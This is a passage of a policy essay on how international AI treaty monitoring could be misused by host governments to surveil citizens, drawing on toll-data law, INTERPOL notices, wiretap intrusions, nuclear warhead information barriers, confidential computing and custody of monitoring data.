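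Germany's original toll law allowed officials to use the data only to collect and enforce the toll. In August 2003, a local court in Gummersbach nevertheless ordered the seizure of toll data in a case about a stolen truck, interpreting the limit narrowly in light of the general rules for criminal investigations. The federal data protection commissioner asked for a clarification, and in 2004 parliament explicitly banned anyone from handing over, using or seizing the data under other laws. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a paper by parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), recounts this history.

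The ban came under pressure in 2005, after a driver used his truck to kill someone and prosecutors couldn't use the toll data. The federal interior minister said his ministry was drafting a bill to lift the ban. *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, called the plan disproportionate because police already solved more than 90 percent of capital crimes. Parliament's research service concluded that the ban clearly applied. It thought a constitutional problem could arise if toll data were ever the only way to solve such a crime, and suggested that parliament consider relaxing the ban.

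Politicians again sought access to the toll data in 2017. Guido Wolf, the justice minister of Baden-Württemberg, suggested allowing it for the most serious crimes, with a judge's approval. His counterpart in Rhineland-Palatinate replied that this would break a promise to citizens, according to DW's *Traceable on the autobahn?* (2017). A month later, the justice minister of North Rhine-Westphalia told his state parliament that the government planned no change, but he called for one himself about a week later (kleineAnfragen's *Maut-Daten zur Strafverfolgung* reproduces the opposition's question about the reversal).

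Toll Collect, the operator, still tells the public in *Data protection* that investigators can't get toll data for any purpose. The latest amendment, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), leaves the ban in place but lets toll inspectors read more from a truck's device, in many cases including where and when its operating status changed over the previous ten hours. An AI treaty could develop the same way, with monitors asking for more detailed readings every few years without ever breaking the limit on what the readings may be used for.

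Germany also limits how much data there is to misuse. Toll Collect's *Data protection & security* explains that the system deletes images of vehicles exempt from the toll within fractions of a second. The federal government's bill *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2021) called for operators to anonymize position data as soon as they had identified the toll roads used, and to delete it within 120 days. If a later government repealed the ban on police use, it would get months of position data instead of twenty years' worth.

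### INTERPOL notices against exiles

Article 3 of INTERPOL's constitution forbids the international police organization from taking part in political, military, religious or racial matters. Its 196 member countries can still use it to pursue opponents abroad, because they decide whom to report. A red notice is a request to police worldwide to find a person and, where their law allows, arrest them pending extradition. A diffusion is a similar request that one country sends directly to others.

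A task force at INTERPOL screens these requests, and a separate commission hears complaints from the people named in them. INTERPOL issued 15,548 red notices in 2024. That year the task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions, up from 1,598 in 2023, according to Red Notice Monitor. Of these, 194 (about 8 percent) fell under Article 3, which covers political cases, and another 111 under Article 2, which covers human rights, according to a law firm's summary, Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024*. The rest had other problems, such as failing to meet the criteria for a notice.

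The complaints commission removed at least 322 more notices in 2024, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026). It received 2,586 admissible requests that year, up from 975 in 2017 (Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024* (2026)). Some requesters only wanted to see their files, so the increase doesn't measure abuse. The removals show that screening misses some improper notices and that complaints can get some of them removed. But nobody knows how many people named in improper notices never complained.

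A request that INTERPOL later drops can still do serious harm to the person it names. Igor Pestrikov fled Russia in 2022 after he refused to sell metal products to buyers chosen by the government. He couldn't rent an apartment for the two years that a Russian diffusion against him was active, JURIST reports. INTERPOL removes a deleted red notice from its own databases immediately and tells all members within a day, according to its *Compliance and review*, but it can't erase copies in national police databases.

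Some governments avoid the screening by using INTERPOL's messaging system to trace people abroad instead of issuing a notice that the target could challenge, according to a BBC investigation cited by JURIST. In 2025, INTERPOL quietly dropped some of its extra measures against Russian abuse. That year, the US group Freedom House recorded 11 incidents in which governments used notices or diffusions to repress people abroad, and named Egypt, Kuwait and Turkmenistan among those responsible (Red Notice Monitor).

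An AI treaty could create a similar channel. A government might report chips rented by an exiled opposition group as a suspected hidden training run and ask the treaty body who controls them. The treaty body could investigate without telling that government the answer. It would also need to keep a record of informal messages between national authorities, because a government might otherwise ask a friendly counterpart for the name.

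### Intruders in wiretap systems

In the Greek and American cases, the host governments were victims of outsiders who exploited access that phone companies had built or bought for lawful surveillance.

From 2004 to 2005, intruders tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs the operation. Vodafone Greece's Ericsson switches contained a lawful wiretap function that Vodafone wasn't using. Vodafone hadn't bought the separate software for managing wiretaps, which would have kept a record of them. The intruders installed their own program, turned on the wiretap function and sent copies of the calls to prepaid phones.

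Investigators found the program only because an update to it interfered with text message delivery. Vodafone removed the program within days, which probably warned the intruders and made them harder to trace. A Greek regulator later fined the company €76 million. In 2015, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official, but no trial has settled who was responsible.

A 1994 US law known as CALEA requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024, US officials discovered that hackers they linked to the Chinese government, a group called Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these companies. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information covered by court-ordered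 surveillance requests. The announcement didn't establish that the hackers could start their own wiretaps. But even a list of targets would help a foreign intelligence service, because it could reveal which of its agents the FBI had noticed.

In response, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that CALEA already required phone companies to protect their networks against intruders. The commission withdrew the ruling that November, under new leadership.

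For treaty equipment, the Greek case is the more useful warning. A network tap able to copy all of a data center's traffic would be dangerous even if the treaty allowed only small samples, because someone could turn on the unused capacity. A safer tap would be physically unable to copy more than the sample, and would keep its activity log somewhere the data center's operator can't change it. These precautions would work against a host government as well as a foreign one, provided the host couldn't replace the device.

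### Why some limits held

At first, the Singaporean and German promises both restricted the data to one purpose without explicitly overriding the general powers of police or courts. The German ban became much stronger once parliament ruled out seizure under any other law. A treaty that limits data to use "only for verification" could also leave such powers in place, so the national laws implementing it should name the police and intelligence powers they override.

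A limit also needs someone who can notice a breach and object. In Germany an independent commissioner did this, and in Singapore a question in parliament revealed the police power. INTERPOL relies on the people named in notices to complain. The Greek taps had no such overseer and were discovered by accident. The secrecy of an AI treaty's records would make such discoveries less likely unless the treaty body had the right to check how the host used the records.

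It is unclear how much each protection contributed. Germany had an explicit ban, an active commissioner, short storage periods and a constitutional court that had recognized a right to control one's personal data. Any one of these might have been enough, or all of them might have been necessary. Toll data may also have been less tempting than a customer registry would be, because it covers trucks and not political activity.

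Singapore's compromise would work badly in a repressive country. Police there could use the data for seven categories of crime, including terrorism, which some governments define broadly enough to include peaceful opposition. A treaty that copied the list would give those governments access in the cases that worry critics. A complete ban would sometimes protect a murderer, as opponents of the German law have argued, but it wouldn't depend on how the host defines a crime.

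None of these cases shows that a ban would restrain an intelligence agency, which can use forbidden data without ever producing it in court.

### Nuclear, chemical and test-ban monitoring

Arms control has no equally well-known case of a host government using treaty data to watch its own citizens. This is weak evidence that governments have refrained from doing so, because nuclear inspectors look for missing uranium and would have little reason to notice police searching treaty records.

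The best-known misuse of a monitoring system was by a foreign government rather than the host. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The reports supported at least part of Iraq's complaint about spying.

Other new uses of arms-control data have been harmless. The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban detects explosions with instruments in the ground, the oceans and the air. Governments openly agreed to share its data with tsunami warning centers, and in 2013 it recorded the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia. Treaty data, like other data, can therefore attract new users, but seismic data would be of little use to a government trying to find dissidents.

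Under nuclear and chemical treaties, cameras at nuclear sites can film workers, and declarations identify the companies that make certain chemicals. But governments usually have strict licensing rules for these plants, and often own the nuclear ones, so the treaty data adds little to what they already know. Unlike data centers, these plants also don't handle the public's private messages.

The arms-control record is therefore most relevant to AI treaty measurements of equipment, such as chip counts and electricity readings. TraceTogether and INTERPOL are closer precedents for customer registries and stored prompts.

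## Information barriers, from nuclear warheads to AI data centers

Nuclear arms control researchers have spent decades studying how to confirm one fact about an object without learning anything else about it. This problem is closely related to keeping host governments from using AI treaty monitoring to spy on their own citizens, though nuclear arms control offers little evidence about such spying itself. Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle 100 warheads. An inspector needs to know that the containers hold real warheads, or the country could dismantle decoys and keep its weapons. But the radiation that would prove this also reveals how the warhead is built. The owner won't show that to a rival, and showing it to an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons could breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

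An information barrier is equipment that takes a secret measurement and displays only an agreed result, usually as a green or red light. Several designs for AI monitoring use the same idea. They also tend to be based on the assumption that the host doesn't need to be kept from seeing the measurement, which suits warheads much better than chatbots.

### Attribute tests and template tests

An attribute test checks whether an object has properties that any warhead of its type would have. The equipment might confirm that the object contains at least an agreed minimum mass of plutonium, with the mix of isotopes used in weapons. A template test compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A lump of weapons plutonium that had never been in a warhead could pass an attribute test, but a template test would probably catch it. However, template tests need a genuine warhead to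 start from, and usually also a stored record of its radiation, which is itself secret.

Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on attribute tests from 1996 to 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. The tests were meant to let the agency monitor material from dismantled weapons while its shape was still secret. They demonstrated prototype equipment and drafted a model agreement, but never put the system into use.

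Britain and Norway later tested an information barrier they had designed together. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed state and Britain played the inspecting country without nuclear weapons, the reverse of their real roles. A radioactive cobalt source replaced the weapon's plutonium.

AI monitoring has rough equivalents of both tests. Checking that a data center stayed below a computing cap is an attribute test. Re-running a declared job to see whether the output matches is closer to a template test.

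### Why both sides have to trust the same box

The inspector could use the box to steal secret data, and the weapon's owner could rig it to pass off a harmless object as a warhead, as Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains. So each side wants to build the box itself and won't accept the other's. Specialists call the owner's assurance that nothing leaks "certification" and the inspector's assurance that the result is real "authentication". According to Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, information barriers make inspection equipment much more complex and both kinds of assurance hard to get.

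Joint inspection has limited value because whoever handles the box last could change it. One remedy is to make many identical copies and let the other side choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. This works for simple devices but badly for electronics, where a tiny change can be almost impossible to find. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, who also led the paper on fingerprinting data center traffic, reports that nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. By comparison, an Nvidia H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors.

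### A warhead test that never records the secret

A better way to protect a secret is to avoid measuring it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented the idea in the 1980s. The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak applied it to warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

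Their method resembles a game with marbles. Alice has two closed cups of 40 marbles each and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number without revealing it. She privately puts 60 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles. If he finds 100 in both, the cups matched, and he has learned nothing more because he already expected 100.

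If Alice is cheating and the second cup holds only 30 marbles, she can prepare one bucket with 60 and another with 70. This works only if Bob pairs the buckets with the cups as she intends. Half the time he won't, and he will find 110 marbles in one bucket and 90 in the other. If they play five times, with fresh buckets each time, her chance of going undetected is 1 in 32. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

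The warhead version uses bubbles instead of marbles. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The host first exposes the tubes in private so that they hold a "negative" image of the genuine warhead. The inspector then decides which set of tubes goes behind which object, and a neutron beam adds the object's positive image. If the object is genuine, the two images cancel out and every tube ends up with the number of bubbles it would have had with nothing in the beam. The tubes contain no electronics that could be hacked.

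Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested this in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), using stacks of aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. They placed seven detectors behind each stack and aimed for about 1,200 bubbles in each one. The table gives the probability that a genuine object would produce results at least as far from the expected count as those measured.

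| Object tested | Probability for a genuine object |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3%, or about 1 in 77 |

The last change was the hardest to detect, and Philippe and colleagues suggested a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases. They also calculated that if the test misses a mismatch one time in ten, a host that presents nine fakes alongside one genuine warhead would escape detection in a single round at most 19 percent of the time. The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it demonstrates the principle but is some way from a usable inspection.

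The secret is safe only if the host is honest. If the object is a fake, the images don't cancel out, and what remains shows the inspector something about how the fake differs from the real warhead. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent. It suits warheads well because the cheater loses its own secret, but it would be much less fair in a data center, where a company that cheated could expose its customers.

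Later work has moved from neutron measurements to cryptography. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that uses zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads without disclosing sensitive details about them. It combines different hash functions, including a Russian standard, so that neither country has to rely on the other's cryptography. So far it has run only in simulations.

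### The two-way barrier problem

A warhead inspection involves two parties and one secret, which belongs to the host. Neither party therefore objects if the host's own officials see it.

In a data center, the AI company wants to protect its model, and users want to protect their conversations. The host government may own the building, supply its power and employ the guards, or be able to give orders to whoever does. To protect users, an information barrier must therefore keep their data from both the foreign inspector and the host, and the inspector must still be able to trust the result.

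Most AI designs solve the one-way version of the problem. Cankaya lists the privacy of AI users first among the system's properties, but the design treats a government and its domestic companies as a single party, as the scheme with a Prover and a Verifier does. That party keeps the readable data, so the design does not protect a company's secrets from its government.

Descriptions of the goal of verification also leave out users' secrets, which neither states nor firms can be relied on to guard. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as confirming claims about AI without compromising the system's security or proprietary information. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without requiring "states or firms to expose their secrets".

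A two-way barrier is harder to build because the host has lasting physical control. It can handle equipment before inspectors arrive and after they leave, cut the power and blame the grid, or order a technician to open a cabinet. Inspectors might notice some of this, but a host that only wanted to read the data would have no reason to falsify the result.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing comes closest to a two-way barrier, because it was originally designed to protect customers from whoever runs the machine. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip. When a protected session starts, the chip creates a temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything the session holds in memory, and destroys the key when the session ends. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending any data, a customer can check the signature against the manufacturer's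 certificate and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If everything works, even data center staff with physical access to the machine can't read what it is processing.

Google, the nonprofit OpenMined and several partners tried this on a commercial AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested the model with private questions on subjects such as weapons and self-harm, without Google seeing the questions or the evaluators seeing the model's weights. The code ran only after both sides had approved it. Encryption took up less than 5 percent of the computing, and the main bottleneck was arranging legal agreements and reviewing code. The test was a big step forward from a pilot two years earlier, which had used GPT-2, an old and tiny model, with five rows of test data.

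The pilot still relied heavily on trust in Google, which owned the model and operated the cloud. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and the evaluators accepted that outsiders could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and checked the report on what software was running. This may be good enough for a safety test between organizations that want to cooperate, but it would not reassure a dissident whose government could give Google orders.

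Trask and colleagues say their main assumption is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude. Companies usually have little reason to, but a government with authority over both could force them. The pilot used an Nvidia processor and Intel's memory protection in Google's cloud, and all three companies are American. Baker and colleagues note that Huawei has also developed or announced a version of confidential computing, so a Chinese cloud could depend on a Chinese manufacturer.

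Users may therefore be safer from their own government when the chips are foreign. If an Nvidia chip runs in a Chinese data center, Beijing controls the building but not the company that issued the chip's certificate. Chinese regulators distrusted this arrangement in the dispute over the H20. A host could reasonably ask for domestic chips to keep foreign spies out, but switching to them would weaken its citizens' protection from their own government.

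The hardware may also not be secure enough. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and a host would have the chips for years. According to Baker and colleagues, manufacturers often face a trade-off between speed and security, and they can't repair many hardware flaws after a chip has left the factory.

Scale is another limit. According to Ansari, confidential computing on AI chips suited small, single-chip tasks in early 2026, while the largest training runs use thousands of chips. The Google pilot also ran on a single H100, with a move to clusters planned next. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trustworthy report from one chip might give auditors too little information about a job spread over many.

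Ordinary users can't easily get this protection yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the interfaces through which four major AI vendors sell access to their models and found no confidential processing of customers' prompts. Google's cloud offers the technology for customers' own programs but not for its Gemini service.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that lets an AI company receive a report about suspected misuse of a protected service, but only after declaring the report to the user. In a test, the user and the company retrieved the same text and the same reason for the disclosure, and the report did not repeat the secret involved. A treaty could require something similar for any result that concerns a particular customer. Host governments would probably want an exception for criminal investigations, and the protection would be worth little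 if they could decide for themselves when the exception applied.

### Rooms within rooms

A trusted cluster depends less on the security of any one chip. In Baker and colleagues' version, the Verifier would secure the computers in an inner room, and the Prover would guard an outer room around them. The Prover would watch the operators and block stray cables and radio signals, perhaps by enclosing the space in a metal cage. It would also compare the outgoing message with the results it expected, which would leave the Verifier little space to hide stolen data.

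Cankaya goes further by proposing three small clusters inside the Prover's data center. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party would each trust one, and the clusters' makers would use different suppliers and software. As in the fingerprinting design, the Prover would supply the readable record of a randomly chosen job. Each cluster would re-run the job and screen it for violations, and a result would leave the room only if all three agreed.

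To fake a result, an attacker would have to compromise all three clusters in the same way and at the same time. The whole facility might fill only three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a data center.

Nobody has built such a facility for a treaty. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes includes a mutually verified data center, possibly in a neutral location, for privacy-preserving checks. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

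In theory, trusted clusters hide a company's data well from foreign inspectors, but they hide almost nothing from the host, because the Prover supplies the readable record and so already has it. Protecting users as well would require the record to arrive in a form that only the approved program could read, which means combining the guarded rooms with confidential computing. The outer room would also need guards who did not answer to the host's security services.

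Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the rooms unnecessary. Cankaya treats them as a second plan for checking AI jobs, to adopt if they mature. The company would prove that a declared job followed the rules, and no outsider would need the record. But the company would still need its own readable copy to produce the proof, so this wouldn't solve the host problem either.

### Devices that both sides can inspect

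Sensors and network taps have to sit next to the chips they monitor, so they can't be kept in a separate guarded room. Baker and colleagues propose joint vetting of these devices, but this would confirm only that each device matched its design, so the devices would pass even if that design gave the host a feed of readable data.

The fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues propose does not require chips that both sides trust. When it needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

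The table compares the three approaches in their current form.

| Approach | Hidden from foreign inspectors | Hidden from the host government | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Model, code and data, apart from the agreed result | Data in use, if the chip resists tampering and the host can't compel both cloud provider and manufacturer | Piloted on one chip; large clusters still to come |
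| Trusted clusters | Everything except the agreed result | Almost nothing, because the Prover supplies the readable record | Design only |
| Mutually vetted taps and sensors | Readable traffic; they receive fingerprints or test results | Almost nothing, if the operator keeps the readable data | Components exist; full systems untested |

### From 8.64 billion records to one bit

Even an imperfect barrier can greatly reduce how much data leaves a site. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips and a sensor on each records its power use once a second. The site would produce 8.64 billion records a day, or about 35 gigabytes at four bytes each.

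If the treaty body receives only "pass" or "fail" each day, it gets one bit a day, or 365 bits a year, about as much as 46 letters of plain text. The full set of readings could show when a small laboratory's chips were busy, but nobody could reconstruct that from 365 bits, so the host could safely receive the same results.

An information barrier protects users only if the raw records stay behind it or are deleted soon after the test, which depends on who stores them. The protection also depends on what the test is.

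### Twenty questions

A one-bit answer carries very little information, but someone who can choose a new question each time can learn a lot from a series of them. Suppose a chatbot has a million account holders and an official wants to know which of them uploaded a leaked document. She can't read the conversations, but she can write the test program, which has access to everything and reports only "pass" or "fail".

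She numbers the accounts and writes a program that reports "fail" if the uploader is in the first half of the list. Either result leaves 500,000 suspects, and the next program splits that group to leave 250,000. Because each result halves the number of suspects, 20 results can distinguish 2^20, or 1,048,576, accounts. At one result a day, she would have a name in under three weeks. For a population of 1.4 billion, she would need 31 results.

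An outsider who saw only the results might mistake them for ordinary compliance checks. If the official already suspected a particular journalist, one answer would be enough to confirm the suspicion.

The surveillance risk depends much more on whether someone can choose new questions for the monitoring program than on how many answers it gives. A fixed program that reports every day whether a site stayed under its computing cap could run for 20 years without identifying anyone. A treaty should therefore limit how often the program can change and keep account names out of its input data. If the program receives only power readings that aren't linked to customers, no series of questions about those readings can lead directly to a name.

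Human auditors would make it harder to control what an inspection reveals. Baker and colleagues describe options ranging from a single yes-or-no answer to auditors who see large amounts of intermediate data and design new tests as they go. Such auditors would catch more cheating, but they could also keep asking for more information.

Cankaya points out that a device could leak information by deliberately producing a wrong result, so that the clusters disagree and no answer comes out. Each such fault could leak one bit to the Verifier. The proposed remedy is to agree on a limit on faults and investigate if it is exceeded.

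### Who has to approve the test program

The host and the treaty body each need a veto over the program. Without the treaty body's veto, the host could run the search for the leaker. The host needs its own veto because it would otherwise fear that a foreign intelligence service had written the test. The pilot with Google worked this way. Cankaya proposes that a simple trusted component confirm that both the Prover and the Verifier have signed a piece of code before it runs.

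But two signatures would not protect users if both governments wanted to find the same people. Cankaya's examples of possible treaty rules include a ban on covert influence campaigns that use AI. Many governments would support such a rule, and some would count an exile's anonymous posts as a violation. The proposed system is also reprogrammable, so inspectors could use new software to screen old records for as long as the Prover keeps them. This makes cheating harder, because a violator can't predict what future software will screen for, but it would also let two governments search last year's conversations for something that was legal at the time.

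A third approver should therefore be able to refuse any program on behalf of users. This could be a privacy office inside the treaty body, whose staff neither the host nor the inspecting states could dismiss. The staff would have to understand the code well enough to recognize a search disguised as a compliance test, and be independent enough to refuse a program even when the governments agreed on it.

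Publishing the program would let others check what it does. Trask and colleagues explain that if anyone can rebuild software from its public source code and get an identical copy, a single honest person can expose a substitute. A human rights group in another country could rebuild the approved program and compare its fingerprint with the one the data center reports. In the pilot, however, outsiders could not reproduce some of the builds. For now, fixing this may be more useful than fixing the encryption.

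Some tests have to stay secret, because a company that knows the questions in advance may find a way to pass while still breaking the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest that an approved program could restrict what the Verifier's secret tests can do, for instance by letting them run a model but not read its weights at will. Trask and colleagues would let each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts used only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Neither safeguard would necessarily prevent a secret test's "pass" or "fail" result from revealing the answer to a forbidden question, so the third approver would have to read the secret tests too, even when the host could not.

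Starting or changing a program should require all three approvals, but any one approver should be able to stop it. This would give the host an easy way to obstruct monitoring, so an unexplained refusal would have to count against it, as turning away an inspector would. The approvers would control only what ran inside the barrier, so a host with a readable copy of the same records could still search them on its own computers without anyone's approval.

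## International custody of monitoring data and the claims of host states

A treaty could keep a host government from searching monitoring data by giving the data, or the keys to it, to the treaty body instead of a national authority. This arrangement is called international custody, and nuclear and chemical treaties have used partial versions of it for decades. Hosts have tested those versions mainly by withholding data from the treaty body, so there is more evidence on whether custody ensures that the treaty body receives the data than on whether it prevents the host's police from using it.

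### Four arrangements

Monitoring data, such as a data center's power readings, can be held in four ways. Under host custody, the operator or the national authority stores the readings, and inspectors ask to see them. Under sealed storage, the disks stay in the building in a tamper-evident box, encrypted with a key that only the treaty body has. Joint custody splits the key between the host and the treaty body, so neither can read the data alone. Under direct transmission, the sensor immediately sends each reading abroad to the treaty body.

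The table assumes that the encryption works and that the host has no other copy.

| Arrangement | Who can read the data | Who can copy it | Who can delay it | Who can destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host custody, access on request | Host; treaty body when the host allows it | Host | Host | Host |
| Sealed storage on site | Treaty body, once its inspectors get in | Host, but only in encrypted form | Host | Host, though the damage would show |
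| Joint custody, split keys | Host and treaty body together | Whoever stores the files, in encrypted form | Either side, by withholding its part of the key | Whoever stores the files; either side can also make them unreadable by destroying its part of the key |
| Direct transmission | Treaty body | Treaty body | Host, by cutting the link | Treaty body; host only before the data leaves |

Sealed storage depends on inspectors noticing if someone has opened the box. Ansari argues that treaty hardware should aim for this kind of tamper evidence, as nuclear inspections do, rather than for being impossible to break into. That standard suits the search for cheats, who want to avoid getting caught. It protects privacy less well, because the treaty body would learn from a broken seal that officials had taken the data but couldn't get it back. Any sealed record about users therefore also needs strong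 encryption.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could read device logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, because sending readings out of the building might worry the owner. This would reassure a host that fears spies. But the supervisor can also read whatever the inspector reads, so this method suits power totals much better than customer information.

A key can be split between the host and the treaty body by treating it as a number marked on the vertical axis of a graph. Someone draws a random sloping line through that mark and gives each party a different point on the line, away from the axis. Two points determine a line, so together the parties can find the key. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere.

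A third holder, such as the independent privacy office that could veto test programs, could protect users from both the host and the treaty body. If any two of the three holders could open a file, the host and the treaty body could overrule the office. If all three had to agree, the host could block every check. Instead, the office could hold two shares and the others one each, with three shares required to open a file. Opening a file would then take the office's approval and that of either the host or the treaty body. A host worried about espionage might still reject this arrangement, since the treaty body and the office could open files without it.

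ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, similarly shares control of the key that protects the internet's main address directory. Staff can use the key only when at least three of seven outside volunteers from different countries take part. But both sites that hold the key are in the United States, so foreign volunteers can prevent its misuse but couldn't stop the US government from closing the buildings.

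### Confidentiality rules and immune archives

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) standard agreement with countries that have no nuclear weapons forbids the agency to share what it learns with any state, organization or person, apart from limited reporting to its own board and staff. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a government considers the design of a plant especially sensitive, the agency has to be willing to examine the drawings in that country and leave them in the government's custody.

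A separate agreement from 1959 makes the IAEA's archives inviolable wherever they are, so a sealed disk owned by the agency has the same legal protection in a host country as in Vienna. This immunity gives the treaty body a strong legal argument, but it can't physically keep anyone out. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iranians pieced together shredded documents and published them. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1980 that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy and its archives, but the ruling couldn't make the documents secret again.

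Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the government that supplies information decides whether it is confidential. Staff of the treaty organization sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and they see only what their work requires. As far as verification allows, they must store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant it came from. A commission settles disputes over leaks. The organization's head can waive the immunity of an employee responsible for a serious leak, but the organization isn't liable.

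An AI treaty could copy most of this, but it would need to close a gap in the convention. Member states may use information they receive in confidence from the organization only for the convention's purposes, but that limit doesn't cover what a government collects from its own companies before passing it on. The US law that implements the convention keeps companies' confidential business information out of public records requests, but lets other federal agencies use it to enforce any law. A national authority for AI that worked the same way could give the police a customer's name without breaking the treaty. Drafters would have to apply the limit to the national authority's own files, or have companies report directly to the treaty body.

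### The test-ban network and the Russian stations that went silent

The nuclear test-ban network is the closest existing model for direct transmission. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations, most of which already work. Host-country institutions, often national geological or defense agencies, run the stations, which send their readings to a data center in Vienna. Member states can receive both the raw data and the center's analysis, so no single government can quietly alter the record for everyone else.

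An explosion at a missile test site near the Russian village of Nyonoksa on August 8, 2019, killed at least five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Two days later, the Russian stations at Dubna and Kirov, which check the air for radioactive particles, stopped sending data. Stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on August 13. The operators of the Dubna and Kirov stations reported communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, which was correct because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force. Bilibino and Zalesovo were transmitting again by August 20.

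Nobody has shown publicly that Russia cut the links on purpose, although four failures within a week of the accident look suspicious. Direct transmission didn't prevent the interruption, but made it obvious within days. Stations elsewhere had already recorded the explosion, so the treaty organization still had some evidence. A data center would rarely have a similar backup, since only sensors inside can measure what the chips are doing.

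Ten days without transmissions would also matter more in a data center. Under the earlier assumptions about H100 chips, 100,000 of them could complete about a quarter of a 10^26-operation training run in that time. Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases a Verifier could demand that clusters shut down while it investigates a suspected violation. Extending that rule to unexplained losses of transmission would discourage a cheat from cutting the link. But a host state could then cut the link itself to shut down a company it disliked, so the treaty body would need evidence of who caused the failure.

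The test-ban network is a poor model for records about people because hosts can read everything their stations send. Digital signatures show that the readings are genuine but do not conceal them. This suits hosts that worry about hidden messages. In the late 1970s, the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons realized that even a signature could carry a hidden message. Researchers were considering sensors that would report whether a missile silo was occupied without revealing which silo it was. About ten hidden bits in each signature would have been enough to identify one silo among a thousand. Signature methods that allow only one valid signature per message prevent this, so a host could let a sealed "pass" or "fail" leave the country without worrying that the signature contained a hidden message.

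### Iran's sealed recordings

Iran has tested sealed storage more thoroughly than any other country. Its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers let the IAEA install cameras and sensors beyond those it normally uses. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then abandoned its commitments in stages. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that Iran told the agency it would stop the extra monitoring on February 23, 2021. Two days before the deadline, Iran and the agency agreed that necessary monitoring could continue for up to three months.

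The agency's equipment kept recording, but the data stayed under seal in Iran. Iranian state television reported that Iran alone would keep the information, and would hand it over if the United States lifted its sanctions completely within the three months (PressTV (2021)).

An extension expired on June 24 without Iran saying whether it would keep saving footage. According to The Iran Primer, a website on Iranian politics, Iran's ambassador in Vienna called keeping the recordings a "political decision" and said the agency wasn't "entitled" to them. A few days later, the foreign ministry said it had taken "no decision" on deleting them (AFP's *Iran says 'no decision' taken to erase nuclear site tapes* (2021)).

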